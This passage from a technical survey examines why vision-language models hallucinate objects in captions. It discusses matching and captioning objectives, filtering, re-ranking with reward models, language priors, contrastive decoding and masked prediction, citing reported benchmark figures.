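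ALBEF addresses this problem only in its other two losses, which give partial credit to other texts or words that would also fit, as estimated by a slowly updated copy of the model. The matching labels remain yes or no. Kim, Shim and Lee (2025), in *FALCON*, instead trained a scheduler to choose how hard the negatives should be for each example. They report gains for ALBEF, BLIP-2 and SigLIP-2 on a broad range of tasks.

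Deliberately altered captions are more reliably false, but they can teach a model the wrong lesson. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned on such captions. Each image came with its original caption, a false version and a correct paraphrase, for example "cutting board next to pan", "cutting board far from pan" and "cutting board near pan". These are some of the results for captions with a replaced word or phrase:

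| | CLIP | DAC-LLM (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranks above the false caption (%) | 61.6 | 87.6 |
| Original and paraphrase both rank above it (%) | 46.8 | 48.9 |
| Average similarity: original | 0.234 | 0.160 |
| Average similarity: paraphrase | 0.229 | 0.131 |
| Average similarity: false caption | 0.226 | 0.134 |

The fine-tuned model leads by 26 points on the usual test, which leaves out the paraphrase, but by only two when the paraphrase is included. On average, it scores correct paraphrases slightly lower than false captions. Kamath and colleagues explain that every altered caption in its training was false, so the model could succeed just by detecting alterations. When they trained a model on both true and false altered captions, its accuracy on the three-way test was 58.0%, compared with 55.7% after the same training with only false ones and 97% for people.

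These are contrastive models, so the result may not apply equally to every matching head. ALBEF and BLIP take their hard negatives from texts that people wrote for other images, so there is no alteration to detect. *HNC* builds its true and false captions from the same templates, which should also reduce the problem. But a joint network trained to tell original captions from altered ones could learn the same shortcut. A judge that relied on it would penalise accurate but unusual wording and favour the stock phrases that a language prior already makes too likely.

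### Three scores from one BLIP model

BLIP has all three objectives, so its scores can be compared without any difference in training data. Lin and colleagues did this on several tests in which a model chooses a text for an image. SugarCrepe pairs each true caption with one false caption that ChatGPT helped to write, so that both would sound natural. Its "swap" part exchanges two elements of the caption, and its "add" part, the closest to hallucination, inserts something new. Winoground has pairs of images and pairs of captions, and a model gets a point for text only if it chooses the right caption for both images. In the COCO test, the model has to find one of an image's own captions among those of the whole test set. The scores are percentages:

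| Score used | SugarCrepe "swap" | SugarCrepe "add" | Winoground text | COCO image-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 73.8 | 85.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Matching | 81.3 | 87.6 | 35.5 | 71.9 |
| Captioning | 91.0 | 91.0 | 27.5 | 19.7 |
| Captioning, prior divided out | 85.5 | 85.9 | 33.7 | 46.2 |
| Captioning, noise images only | 77.1 | 70.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | near 0 |

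The captioning score is the best of the three on SugarCrepe but far behind the matching score on COCO. The language prior explains much of this reversal, because the true captions in SugarCrepe are more probable as captions whatever the image shows. When BLIP received random noise instead of the photographs, it still chose the true "swap" caption 77.1% of the time, which is higher than the contrastive score's accuracy with the photographs. This bias is hard to detect with text-only models. Two programs that check plausibility and grammar scored about 50%, and three ordinary language models scored between 52% and 67%, so the bias seems to lie in how people phrase captions rather than in English generally.

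Dividing out the prior lowers the captioning score on "swap" from 91.0% to 85.5%. Captioning still scores four points above matching and twelve above the contrastive score, so the prior does not explain all of its lead. Dividing by the full prior can overcorrect. With the best partial correction, captioning reached 92.4% on "swap" and 97.4% on "add".

Winoground is designed to remove the advantage. A model that ignores the images prefers the same caption for both, so it gets one wrong and receives no point. On this test, captioning scores close to guessing, and dividing out the prior brings it almost level with matching. The remaining 1.8-point gap is smaller than the typical variation between random halves of the test, about 2.4 points.

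The prior lowers the captioning score most on COCO, because there are thousands of captions to choose from and a common one can outscore the right one for many images. Dividing out the prior more than doubles the score but leaves it 26 points below matching. When the caption is fixed and the model has to find the image, the prior and the length of the text are the same for every candidate. Captioning then finds the right COCO image 55.6% of the time and matching 54.8%. This suggests that the decoder gets about as much evidence from the image as the matching head does, at least for telling whole scenes apart, and that it does worse at choosing texts because its scores combine that evidence with a prior that Lin and colleagues could only estimate roughly.

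These results also show why a high score on a caption-choosing test is weak evidence that a model won't hallucinate. In much of SugarCrepe, the prior favours the true caption. Hallucination happens when the prior favours false text instead, as when a model adds a fork to its description of a plate of broccoli. A captioning model could score 91% with help from its prior and still mention the fork because of that same prior.

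### Why recognising a false caption doesn't prevent one

Saito and colleagues found this conflict within a single recent model, Meta's Llama-4. They took sentences from other models' image descriptions, paired each with a random picture to reduce the influence of the image, and measured the probability Llama-4's decoder assigned to each sentence. The hallucinated sentences were more probable than the correct ones, and the trend was similar with the right pictures. Yet Llama-4 judged the sentences fairly well when asked to rate their correctness from 0 to 100. Its AUROC, the chance that a correct sentence gets a higher rating than a wrong one, was about 81% for descriptions from two of the models, compared with 50% for guessing.

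BLIP also separates judging captions from writing them. It doesn't run the matching head while writing a caption, so the decoder never receives the head's output. The head also needs a finished text, so it can't judge a partial caption such as "a kitchen with a refrigerator and a".

Training with the matching loss on a false caption changes the matching head and the weights it shares with the decoder, but it doesn't directly lower the decoder's probability of writing a false word such as "microwave". The false captions also come from other images in the batch, so the matching head isn't trained on the decoder's own mistakes. An output of "mismatched" also doesn't show which word was wrong or what should have replaced it.

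A judgement of whether a text matches an image affects the output only if developers use it. They can use it to remove false captions before training, choose among candidate texts after training, or reward better texts.

### Filtering the training captions

For CapFilt, BLIP's own filtering method, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a pre-trained BLIP model on COCO, one as a captioner with the captioning loss and one as a filter with the contrastive and matching losses. The captioner wrote a new caption for each web image. The filter then checked this caption and the original web text, and discarded any text that the matching head classified as mismatched. The researchers added the human-written captions to the remaining data and pre-trained a new model on the combined data.

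With 14 million training images, using BLIP's captioner and filter together raised CIDEr on NoCaps from 102.2 to 105.1. Using only one of them gave smaller gains. Repeating the original web texts to match the number of texts in the captioned and filtered dataset gave a score of 102.1, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement. The BLIP paper reports no hallucination scores, and a higher CIDEr doesn't guarantee that captions mention fewer objects that aren't in the image.

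The filter has to differ enough from the captioner to catch its errors. It rejected 25% of the new captions when the two were separate copies, but only 8% when they shared most of their weights, and CIDEr was 1.6 lower with sharing. Li and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since a filter with the captioner's weights tends to accept the captioner's errors. Larger models have the same weakness. In tests by Saito and colleagues, GPT-4o and Llama-4 were each worse than the other model at finding errors in their own captions. On GPT-4o's captions, the AUROC was 58.2% for GPT-4o and 67.8% for Llama-4, and on Llama-4's captions it was 59.9% for Llama-4 and 63.9% for GPT-4o.

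They also measured how filtering affects hallucinations in the data. Of the sentences that GPT-4o wrote, 8.2% were wrong, compared with 5.0% of the fifth that Llama-4 rated highest. Keeping only that fifth reduces the error rate by about 40% but discards four out of five sentences.

Some of the reduction may come from choosing vaguer sentences rather than more accurate ones. The opening sentence of a description usually gives a general overview and contains fewer errors than the next few. Judges also rate opening sentences more highly whether or not they are correct, even when given each sentence separately. GPT-4o wrote an average of 6.4 sentences per image, so opening sentences could fill most of the top fifth. A model trained on such a selection might hallucinate less mainly because it learned to leave out details. Saito and colleagues trained CLIP on filtered captions, which mostly improved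 retrieval, but they did not train a captioning model to see whether it hallucinated less.

### Re-ranking candidates

Re-ranking leaves the captioning model unchanged. The model proposes several continuations, a judge scores them against the image, and only the best one stays. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, compared two kinds of judge on LLaVA-1.5-7B. One was an existing method that uses a CLIP-like contrastive model. The other was a reward model, which they built from PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, and trained on pairs of answers about the same image. In each pair, one answer $t^+$ was free of hallucinations and the other, $t^-$, was not. The loss for the reward $r$ is:

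$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,t^+)-r(x,t^-)\big)+\big(r(x,t^+)-1\big)^2+r(x,t^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the better answer's reward above the worse one's, and the other two pull these rewards towards 1 and 0 respectively. This is close to the matching objective, except that the false texts contain hallucinations instead of describing some other image. The reward model gave the higher reward to the right answer in 82% of held-out pairs and in 68% of pairs from a different collection.

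While LLaVA writes, it samples 30 possible next sentences. The reward model scores the description so far with each of them added, LLaVA continues from the best, and the process repeats until the description ends. The judging happens only at the end of a sentence because unfinished text can get a low score just for being unfinished. These are the results on 5,000 COCO images:

| Judge | CHAIR-i (%) | CHAIR-s (%) | Object recall (%) | Length |
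|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.1 | 48.9 | 81.3 | 90 |
| contrastive model | 9.5 | 37.5 | 80.1 | 89 |
| reward model | 4.5 | 18.2 | 76.0 | 96 |
| reward model and recall score | 7.7 | 32.6 | 81.6 | 105 |

Re-ranking with the contrastive judge cut the share of descriptions containing a hallucination by almost a quarter, with little loss of recall or length. This is surprising because a BLIP model and a CLIP model trained for fine distinctions both had an AUROC below 53% on HalDec-Bench. But that benchmark compares sentences about different images, which requires scores on a common scale. Re-ranking compares texts for the same image, so any offset in the contrastive score that depends only on the image cancels out. In addition, CHAIR counts only objects, while many of the errors in HalDec-Bench concern attributes.

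The reward model cut the share much further, from 48.9% to 18.2%, but the descriptions mentioned fewer of the objects in the image. The last row of the table adds a second score, based on an object detector, which is higher when a description covers more of the detected objects. When the reward model had a weight of one quarter and this score had a weight of three quarters, LLaVA mentioned as many real objects as before and wrote longer descriptions, and a third fewer of them contained hallucinations.

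That balance did not work on AMBER, where the same setting raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 31.8% to 37.7%, while coverage of real objects rose from 49.3% to 63.8%. The reward model alone cut the share from 31.8% to 15.9% and raised coverage slightly, to 52.4%, so the improvement didn't come from mentioning fewer real objects. It requires more computation, because LLaVA has to generate 30 sentences for each one it keeps.

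### Rewards during training

A judge can also supply the reward in a further round of training, as CIDEr does in self-critical training. A matching score or reward model takes the image into account, which CIDEr does not. This method also penalises the decoder for its own false sentences, unlike the matching loss in pre-training. After training, the model needs no judge or extra candidates.

The model could learn to get high scores from the judge instead of describing the image. A judge that is right on 68% of unfamiliar pairs makes many errors, and training can exploit them much more thoroughly than choosing among 30 sentences can. Mañas and colleagues also tested LLaVA-RLHF, which had been trained this way with a reward based on human preferences. It hallucinated in 57.2% of its COCO descriptions, compared with 48.9% for LLaVA-1.5. Its descriptions were a third longer but mentioned no more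 of the real objects. The two models were trained separately, so the difference may not be due to the reward, but rewarding answers that people prefer doesn't guarantee better grounding.

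## How the captioning objective both grounds words and teaches guessing

Contrastive and matching losses score a whole text against an image, while the captioning loss scores each word as the decoder predicts it. Captioning therefore ties individual words to the image more closely, because it directly trains choices such as "oven" or "microwave". But the same loss also rewards the model for guessing objects that usually appear in similar scenes, even if it can't detect them.

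### One caption, word by word

Take a training photograph with the caption "a black dog asleep on a red sofa". These invented probabilities show how much the image helps the decoder to predict each word:

| Next word | Probability without the image | Probability with the image | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| black | 0.01 | 0.25 | 3.22 |
| dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
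| asleep | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| on | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| red | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3.22 |
| sofa | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 |

Grammar makes "a" and "on" almost as easy to predict without the image as with it. The colours depend on the image most, because nothing earlier in the sentence determines them. "Sofa" is in between, because dogs sleep on a limited range of things. The reductions add up to 12.5, which is the log-ratio $\log p(t \mid x)/p(t)$ for the whole caption. Contrastive and matching models estimate that total as a single number, while the captioning objective has a separate term for each word.

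Each term produces its own correction. If $z_v$ is the decoder's score for the vocabulary word $v$ before the softmax (its logit), the derivative of the loss at position $k$ is:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_k}{\partial z_v} = p(v \mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},x) - \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v = w_k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that early in training, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 and "cat" 0.3. The derivatives are −0.6 and 0.3, so training pushes the score of "dog" up and the score of "cat" down, half as hard. The correction passes back through the decoder to the cross-attention layers, where the decoder took a weighted sum of the patch vectors. Through this sum, each patch receives a correction proportional to its weight. If the decoder relied mainly on the patches showing the animal's head, those vectors change most, and the encoder learns to make them differ between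 dogs and cats.

The gradient from a contrastive loss depends on how well the model picked out the text as a whole. Once "black dog" is enough to rule out the other texts in the batch, the gradient is close to zero for the entire caption, including "red" and "sofa". With a captioning loss, the error for "red" stays large until the model predicts it, however well it predicted "dog".

The captioning loss doesn't require the decoder to use the right patches. It could predict "sofa" from the cushions or the lighting of a living room. Many LVLM recipes also freeze the encoder, so only the language model and the network connecting it to the encoder are trained. When the preceding words already make the next one very likely, little error remains. If the text "a plate of food with broccoli and a" alone gives "fork" a probability of 0.9, the loss's derivative with respect to the "fork" logit is only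 −0.1, whether or not the model can recognise a fork. Captioning therefore provides the least visual training on words that the language prior already predicts well, which is why some newer methods give more weight to words that depend on the image.

### Why guessing lowers the loss

In some photographs of laid tables, the cutlery is too small for the encoder to make out. If the model gives "fork" a probability of 1%, its loss is 4.6 when the human caption continues with "fork". At 10%, the loss is 2.3. When the caption continues with something else, the higher probability adds only about 0.1 to the loss, because it takes a little from each of the other words. So 10% gives a lower average loss than 1% if "fork" comes next in more than about 4% of these captions. The model can learn this just from the association between forks and tables, without any evidence of a fork in the image.

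Leaving the fork out doesn't necessarily avoid a high loss, because the model also has to predict where the caption ends. If the human caption goes on to mention a fork, a model that predicted the end with high probability has a high loss. The loss also treats a real object that the annotator didn't mention the same as an invented one, since neither is the next word. The training texts rarely show how to say that something is unclear.

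These probabilities are sensible predictions, but they can cause errors when the model has to choose a word. If it samples, it names a fork in a tenth of such captions, whether or not the image contains one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so the model names a fork only when "fork" ranks first, but then it does so for every image that looks the same to the encoder. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes the general point that the same model can predict text or generate it, although the two tasks have different requirements.

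### How errors accumulate in long descriptions

When the model writes by itself, the preceding words include any mistakes it has already made. Suppose "knife" comes next in 40% of training captions that have just mentioned a fork and in 5% of similar captions that haven't. The association was sound in training, where most of the forks mentioned were actually in the images. But once the model has wrongly written "fork", it becomes eight times as likely to write "knife" next.

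Even accurate wording can affect how much a model hallucinates. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model continue descriptions from either a neutral opening or one with extra adjectives but no extra objects. With continuations of the same length, CHAIR-s was 20.0% after the neutral opening and 31.7% after the descriptive one. CHAIR-i barely changed (23.7% to 24.1%), so the descriptive opening probably led the model to name more objects rather than making each mention less reliable.

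Length raises CHAIR-s in the same way, since each extra mention could be wrong. But later mentions also seem to depend less on the image. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probability of each word with and without the image vectors. For LLaVA-1.5, the average difference fell from 0.39 in the first half of a description to 0.07 in the second, which means the image made a typical word about 1.5 times as probable at first and only 1.07 times as probable later. For Shikra, another LVLM, the ratio fell from 3.1 to 1.5.

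In *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend by tracking how a model ranked certain words as it described 500 COCO images. As the description went on, words for things in the image fell in rank and hallucinated words rose.

Part of this decline is harmless. Once a description has mentioned a dog, the model can predict later words about the dog from the text. Descriptions also tend to start with the most obvious objects and leave the small and unclear ones for later. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinations come in clusters. This could happen because one false word leads to another, or because part of the image is hard to recognise.

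### Why a good predictor makes errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that generating valid text is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as recognising it. Their theorem allows any prompt, so the prompt can include an image. For one image, let $V$ be the set of true descriptions and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The model doubles as a classifier that accepts a description if its probability is above $1/|E|$. The test set for this classifier is half true descriptions, drawn as in the training data, and half random members of $E$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate ("iiv" is for "Is it valid?"), the probability that the model generates a false description satisfies:

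$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates descriptions that the classifier accepts and how often such descriptions occur in the training data.

Suppose the classifier accepts 4% of the false descriptions and rejects 10% of the true ones, for an error rate of 7%. Each false description it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least 4% of what the model generates. The true descriptions it rejects are the 10% of the training data that lies below the threshold. A calibrated model also generates text from below the threshold 10% of the time, and hardly any of that text can be true, because there are few true descriptions and each one below the threshold has a tiny probability. Adding this to the 4% above the threshold means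 that the model generates false descriptions at least about 14% of the time.

Calibration carries over well to captioning because it uses the same loss as language modelling. If the accepted descriptions were too probable or too improbable as a group, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss. But the result applies to a model that samples. Greedy decoding always produces the same text for an image, which makes $\delta$ close to 1 and the bound useless. Later training on rewards can also break calibration.

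The theorem assumes error-free training data, but web captions contain errors. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when their training data contains errors. The assumption that false descriptions greatly outnumber true ones is easier to meet. With COCO's 80 categories, there are 82,160 possible lists of three objects, and only 10 of them are true for an image containing five of the categories. For a question with two possible answers, $|V|/|E|$ is 1 and the bound is uninformative, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

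The bound is weak for images because the false descriptions are random. Most lists of three objects are absurd for a given kitchen, and a model can reject them as easily as a matching head rejects random texts. The error rate is then low, and so is the bound. The bound becomes informative only if $E$ is limited to descriptions that suit the scene. Even a model that recognizes false descriptions well can still make errors in generation, since the bound guarantees errors only when recognition is poor.

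Some causes of error apply to images better than others. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern. Most of what a caption mentions is visible in the image, so this applies mainly to names, such as those of people or places. In their other example, which fits images more closely, a model that predicts each word from only the two before it can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", so it is wrong at least half the time over a balanced set of sentences. Similarly, a decoder can't tell an image of a mouse from an image of a stapler if its encoder produces identical vectors for both.

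They also argue that models continue to guess after pre-training because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". POPE gives none either, since it accepts only "yes" or "no". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident. A right answer would then earn one point and a wrong one would lose three, so guessing below that confidence would lower the model's score on average.

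### Subtracting the prior during generation

If the language prior causes hallucinations, weakening it while the model writes should prevent some of them. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, tried this by running the model twice for each word, once with the image $x$ and once with a noisy copy $x'$. Despite its name, the method has nothing to do with contrastive pre-training. It combines the logits $z$ of the two runs:

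$$z_{\text{new}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w \mid x) - \alpha\,z(w \mid x')$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1. If the noisy copy carried no information about the image, its logits would represent the prior, and the formula would remove half of that prior. In the keyboard example, the lead of "mouse" over "stapler" would shrink from 6:1 to 1.2:1. To keep rare words from being chosen by accident, a filter discards every word with less than a tenth of the top word's original probability.

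Adding noise to the image seemed to make models rely more on their priors. As the noise in a picture of a black banana increased, a model became less likely to call the banana black and more likely to call it yellow or green. Models also more often hallucinated common COCO objects and objects that usually appear with a dining table. On POPE, the method raised accuracy by up to 5.8 points and F1 by up to 7.4. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes variants that remove the image, add a misleading instruction, or compare different crops of the image.

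The POPE gains were measured against sampling, which is a poor way to answer yes/no questions. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, give an example in which LLaVA assigns 91.2% to "no", the right answer, and 8.8% to "yes", so sampling gets it wrong 8.8% of the time. The filter alone fixes this by removing "yes", whose probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so the contrast contributes nothing.

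With greedy decoding, the contrast mainly turned "no" into "yes". On COCO's random questions, where LLaVA said "yes" too rarely, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from another collection, where it already said "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Answering "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close did better on the COCO questions, at 89.6%. Captions have no such imbalance to correct, and there the contrast raised CHAIR-s from 21.6% to 25.4%.

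Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the test to newer models. These are the CHAIR-s scores for descriptions of 500 COCO images, in percent:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with contrast and filter | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
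| Sampling with filter only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

In all three models, the filter gives lower scores without the contrast than with it. Greedy decoding does best, and its lead over contrastive decoding exceeds sampling error for LLaVA and Qwen but not for InternVL. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA's CHAIR-s fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. The subtraction therefore did not cause the improvement in the original experiments.

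### What the failure does and doesn't refute

The noisy image was a poor estimate of the prior. In Yin and colleagues' tests, LLaVA still answered 76.7% of the COCO questions correctly from the noisy images alone, so subtracting those logits removes visual evidence along with the prior. The noise also made "no" more likely, so subtracting the logits favoured "yes". Bendre and colleagues found that the subtraction pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's false "yes" answers further towards "yes".

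Chen and colleagues tested the subtraction separately from the filter and the rest of the description. For each of 2,000 COCO images, a model had to choose the one object present from five options. They measured how often each method raised the true object's logit relative to the average logit of the false ones. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the noisy-image method raised it for only 41.6% of images, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. AvisC, which alters the image vectors inside the model instead of the image, raised it for 98.3%, and accuracy rose to 83.1%. Tripling $\alpha$ lowered the noisy-image method's accuracy to 63.3% and raised AvisC's to 87.2%.

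A better reference can therefore make the correction favor the right answer. But the model sampled its answers, so some of AvisC's gain may come from making the model more likely to pick its top answer, as greedy decoding does. Choosing from five options is also easier than writing a description.

The keyboard example gives a more basic reason not to expect much from subtracting the language prior on COCO, where images resemble those in training and the prior usually helps. Subtraction can therefore fail on ordinary photographs even if the prior causes many of the errors, because the prior also prevents others.

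Strengthening the image's influence by other means has worked better. Li and colleagues run the prompt with and without the image, take the difference between the model's internal states, and add it at every layer as the model generates text. They also mix in predictions from earlier layers. Together, these changes reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 46.4% to 20.4% with greedy decoding, while visual contrastive decoding gave 47.4%. CHAIR alone can't show how much of the drop comes from naming fewer objects, and the use of earlier layers may account for some of it. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the prior as a cause.

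The prior explains only part of hallucination. If it explained all of it, the hallucinated words would be the ones that depended least on the image. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 50 images and got an AUROC of 0.588, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. A word can depend strongly on the image and still be wrong, as when the encoder confuses one object with another.

Subtracting the prior also does not give a model the option of not answering. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked nine LVLMs to name the dishes in photographs, using ordinary visual contrastive decoding. The models declined to answer 3 times in 21,816. Telling them that they could answer "unknown" made refusals more likely, but the subtraction often cancelled this increase, because the instruction had an even stronger effect on the run with the noisy image, which is the one subtracted. They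 fixed this by leaving the instruction out of the subtraction. On questions from blind users, many of them unanswerable from the photograph, the new method beat every existing method tested on all nine models when correct answers and justified refusals both earned credit.

### Images that contradict expectations

The clearest test of a language prior is an image for which the expected answer is wrong. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ViLP benchmark, which has 300 questions with three images each. One image fits expectations, and the other two, made with image generators, contradict them. For example, a question about the shape of a football comes with a picture of a ring-shaped one. Each question follows a true statement that hints at the usual answer.

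Without any image, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 92.3% of the questions and never gave either of the unexpected answers. With the images, it was right in 91.0% of the expected cases and 66.2% of the unexpected ones. People scored 98.3% on the unexpected cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 71.3% on the expected cases and 29.7% on the unexpected ones. These models are now old, but the gap shows how much they relied on the prior when text and image disagreed.

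Some of the gap has other causes. Strange generated images may themselves be hard to recognise, and a wrong answer is not always the expected one. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.7% largely because it wrote long analyses instead of the single word requested. Removing the hints lowered GPT-4o's score on the unexpected images to 56.0% but raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's to 37.7%. The hints therefore misled the weaker model and apparently helped the stronger one understand the question.

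Luo and colleagues also used damaged images in training. Their method, Image-DPO, keeps the question and answer fixed and trains the model to make the answer more probable with the intact image than with a blurred, pixelated or edited copy. An answer that follows from the text alone is equally probable with both, so the model can improve only by using the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the unexpected images rose from 29.7% to 34.2%, and its CHAIR-s fell from 49.1% to 45.0%. The 13-billion-parameter version's CHAIR-s fell from 48.3% to 42.6%. These gains are modest. The loss compares whole answers, so the model can reduce it by making a few words depend heavily on the image while the rest still come from the prior.

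## Changing which words the captioning objective trains

The ordinary captioning loss weights every word equally and lets the model use all the preceding words, so much of the training goes to words that are easy to predict from the text alone. To counter this, some researchers hide part of the text so that the model has to rely mostly on the image. Others keep the text and give certain words more weight in the loss.

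### What the model can use to predict a word

The captioning objective described so far is causal, which means that the model predicts each word from the ones before it. Prefix prediction gives the model the opening words and trains it on the rest. Masked prediction hides some words and lets the model use the text on both sides of each gap. Parallel prediction hides the whole text, and the model has to predict every word at once. For the caption "a black dog asleep on a red sofa", the model always has the image, plus this much of the text:

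| Type of prediction | Text available for "dog" | Text available for "sofa" | Words in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | a black | a black dog asleep on a red | all eight |
| Prefix (first three words given) | no prediction needed | a black dog asleep on a red | the last five |
| Masked ("dog" and "sofa" hidden) | a black … asleep on a red … | a black … asleep on a red … | dog, sofa |
| Parallel | none | none | all eight |

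Prefix prediction leaves the loss on "sofa" unchanged because it only removes the loss on the caption's opening words, where the preceding text helps least with prediction. If the prefix contains only the image, the loss is the same as in causal prediction.

The text can help more in predicting a word under masked prediction than under causal prediction, because the model also has the words that come after it. In the caption "a black dog asleep on a red sofa", causal prediction of "dog" has only "a black" as text, which could continue in many ways. If "dog" is the only masked word, the model also has "asleep on a red sofa", which leaves few candidates besides dogs and cats.

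Parallel prediction removes the help that earlier words give. When the words "a plate of food with broccoli and a" already give "fork" a probability of 0.9, the image can reduce the loss on that word by at most 0.11. In parallel prediction, the model has only the image and the word's position, ninth in the caption. If "fork" has a probability of 0.001 based on position alone, its loss is 6.9, and only the image can lower it. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar et al., 2023) applies the same argument to position in a causal model, where the first words of a caption probably do more to train the vision encoder than the later ones do.

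However, hiding the text only stops a parallel model from relying on associations between words. The model can still predict "fork" from the plate and tablecloth in an image without detecting a fork.

Parallel prediction is also poorly suited to writing captions, because the model chooses each word separately. If half the captions for a photograph begin "a black dog" and half begin "a dog sleeping", the second word is "black" or "dog" and the third is "dog" or "sleeping", so the model may write "a dog dog". Tschannen and colleagues therefore used parallel prediction for a random 75% of training examples and causal prediction for the rest, with the same decoder. They found that neither hiding only some of the words nor reversing the word order in half the captions improved the vision encoder. They evaluated the encoders on classification, captioning and question answering, but did not measure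 hallucination.

Diffusion models use masked prediction to write text. They start with every word masked and fill in a few at a time, using the words already filled in on either side. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Token Commits*, tested five diffusion models that take images as input, and all five hallucinated. The models answered "yes" to between 6% and 43% of false statements about objects, counts, attributes and relations. The model with the lowest rate also rejected nearly half of the true statements.

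In 78% of hallucinated mentions in COCO captions, the false object was already the model's stable first choice before the model wrote it, typically two steps earlier. Correct answers settle early too, so an early choice isn't a sign of error. But the finding suggests that these models don't hallucinate merely because they write a word too soon. Wang and colleagues had no causal model trained on the same data for comparison, so their results can't show whether masked prediction leads to more or less hallucination.

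### Why random masking teaches little about objects

Masked prediction usually hides 15% of the words at random, a rate that researchers took from BERT, whose training texts are much longer than captions. With the eight-word caption about the dog, there is a 27% chance that this hides nothing, and it may hide only "a" or "on". *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that no word was hidden in 36% of the sentences used to train LXMERT, an early model with a matching loss. Across LXMERT's data and two other collections, 45% to 50% of the hidden items were punctuation or common words such as "of".

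The image hardly helped LXMERT predict those. The right answer was among its top five predictions 96% of the time without the image and 98% with it. For other words, the image raised that rate from 56% to 76%. In one example, the hidden word was "motorcycle" in "A person performs a stunt jump on a motorcycle". Without the image, the model's top guesses were "building", "wall", "beach", "field" and "street". Adding the image reduced the loss from 3.96 to 0.25.

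Bitton and colleagues then retrained LXMERT on 10% and 20% of the data. Hiding one random word per sentence gave better question answering than the 15% rule, and hiding one word that names an object gave better results still. Hiding a word in every sentence therefore helps, and so does choosing the right word. With all the data, the advantage of hiding object words was small on two of the three tests.

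*Leveraging per Image-Token Consistency for Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) combines masking with matching. It replaces words that are important to the image with alternatives from a language model, then trains the vision-language model to predict whether each word in the sentence fits the image. Unlike in ordinary matching, the training labels mark which words are wrong.

### Masking only the objects

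Dai and colleagues added a loss called object-masked language modelling (ObjMLM) to their captioning model to reduce hallucination. A program uses exact matching to find the names of COCO and NoCaps object categories in each training text, and replaces each name with a single mask, even if it has two words. "A dog on a couch next to a teddy bear" becomes "a … on a … next to a …". The model predicts the missing names from the image and the remaining words. Because all the listed names are masked together, the model can't use "couch" to guess "dog".

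The paper describes the hidden objects as appearing in the image, but the program checks only the text. If a web text mentions a dog that isn't in the image, the loss rewards the model for guessing "dog".

These are the results of adding ObjMLM to captioning during pre-training, with the same fine-tuning and test images as in the comparison of objectives:

| Further pre-training | COCO: CIDEr | COCO: CHAIR-s (%) | NoCaps: CIDEr | NoCaps: CHAIR-s (%) |
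|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome: captioning | 120.3 | 9.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 |
| Visual Genome: captioning and ObjMLM | 121.9 | 9.2 | 63.8 | 13.1 |
| CC3M: captioning | 122.3 | 10.9 | 92.1 | 14.5 |
| CC3M: captioning and ObjMLM | 124.5 | 9.0 | 94.0 | 13.1 |
| CC3M: captioning, ObjMLM and word-patch contrastive | 125.1 | 8.8 | 94.5 | 12.5 |

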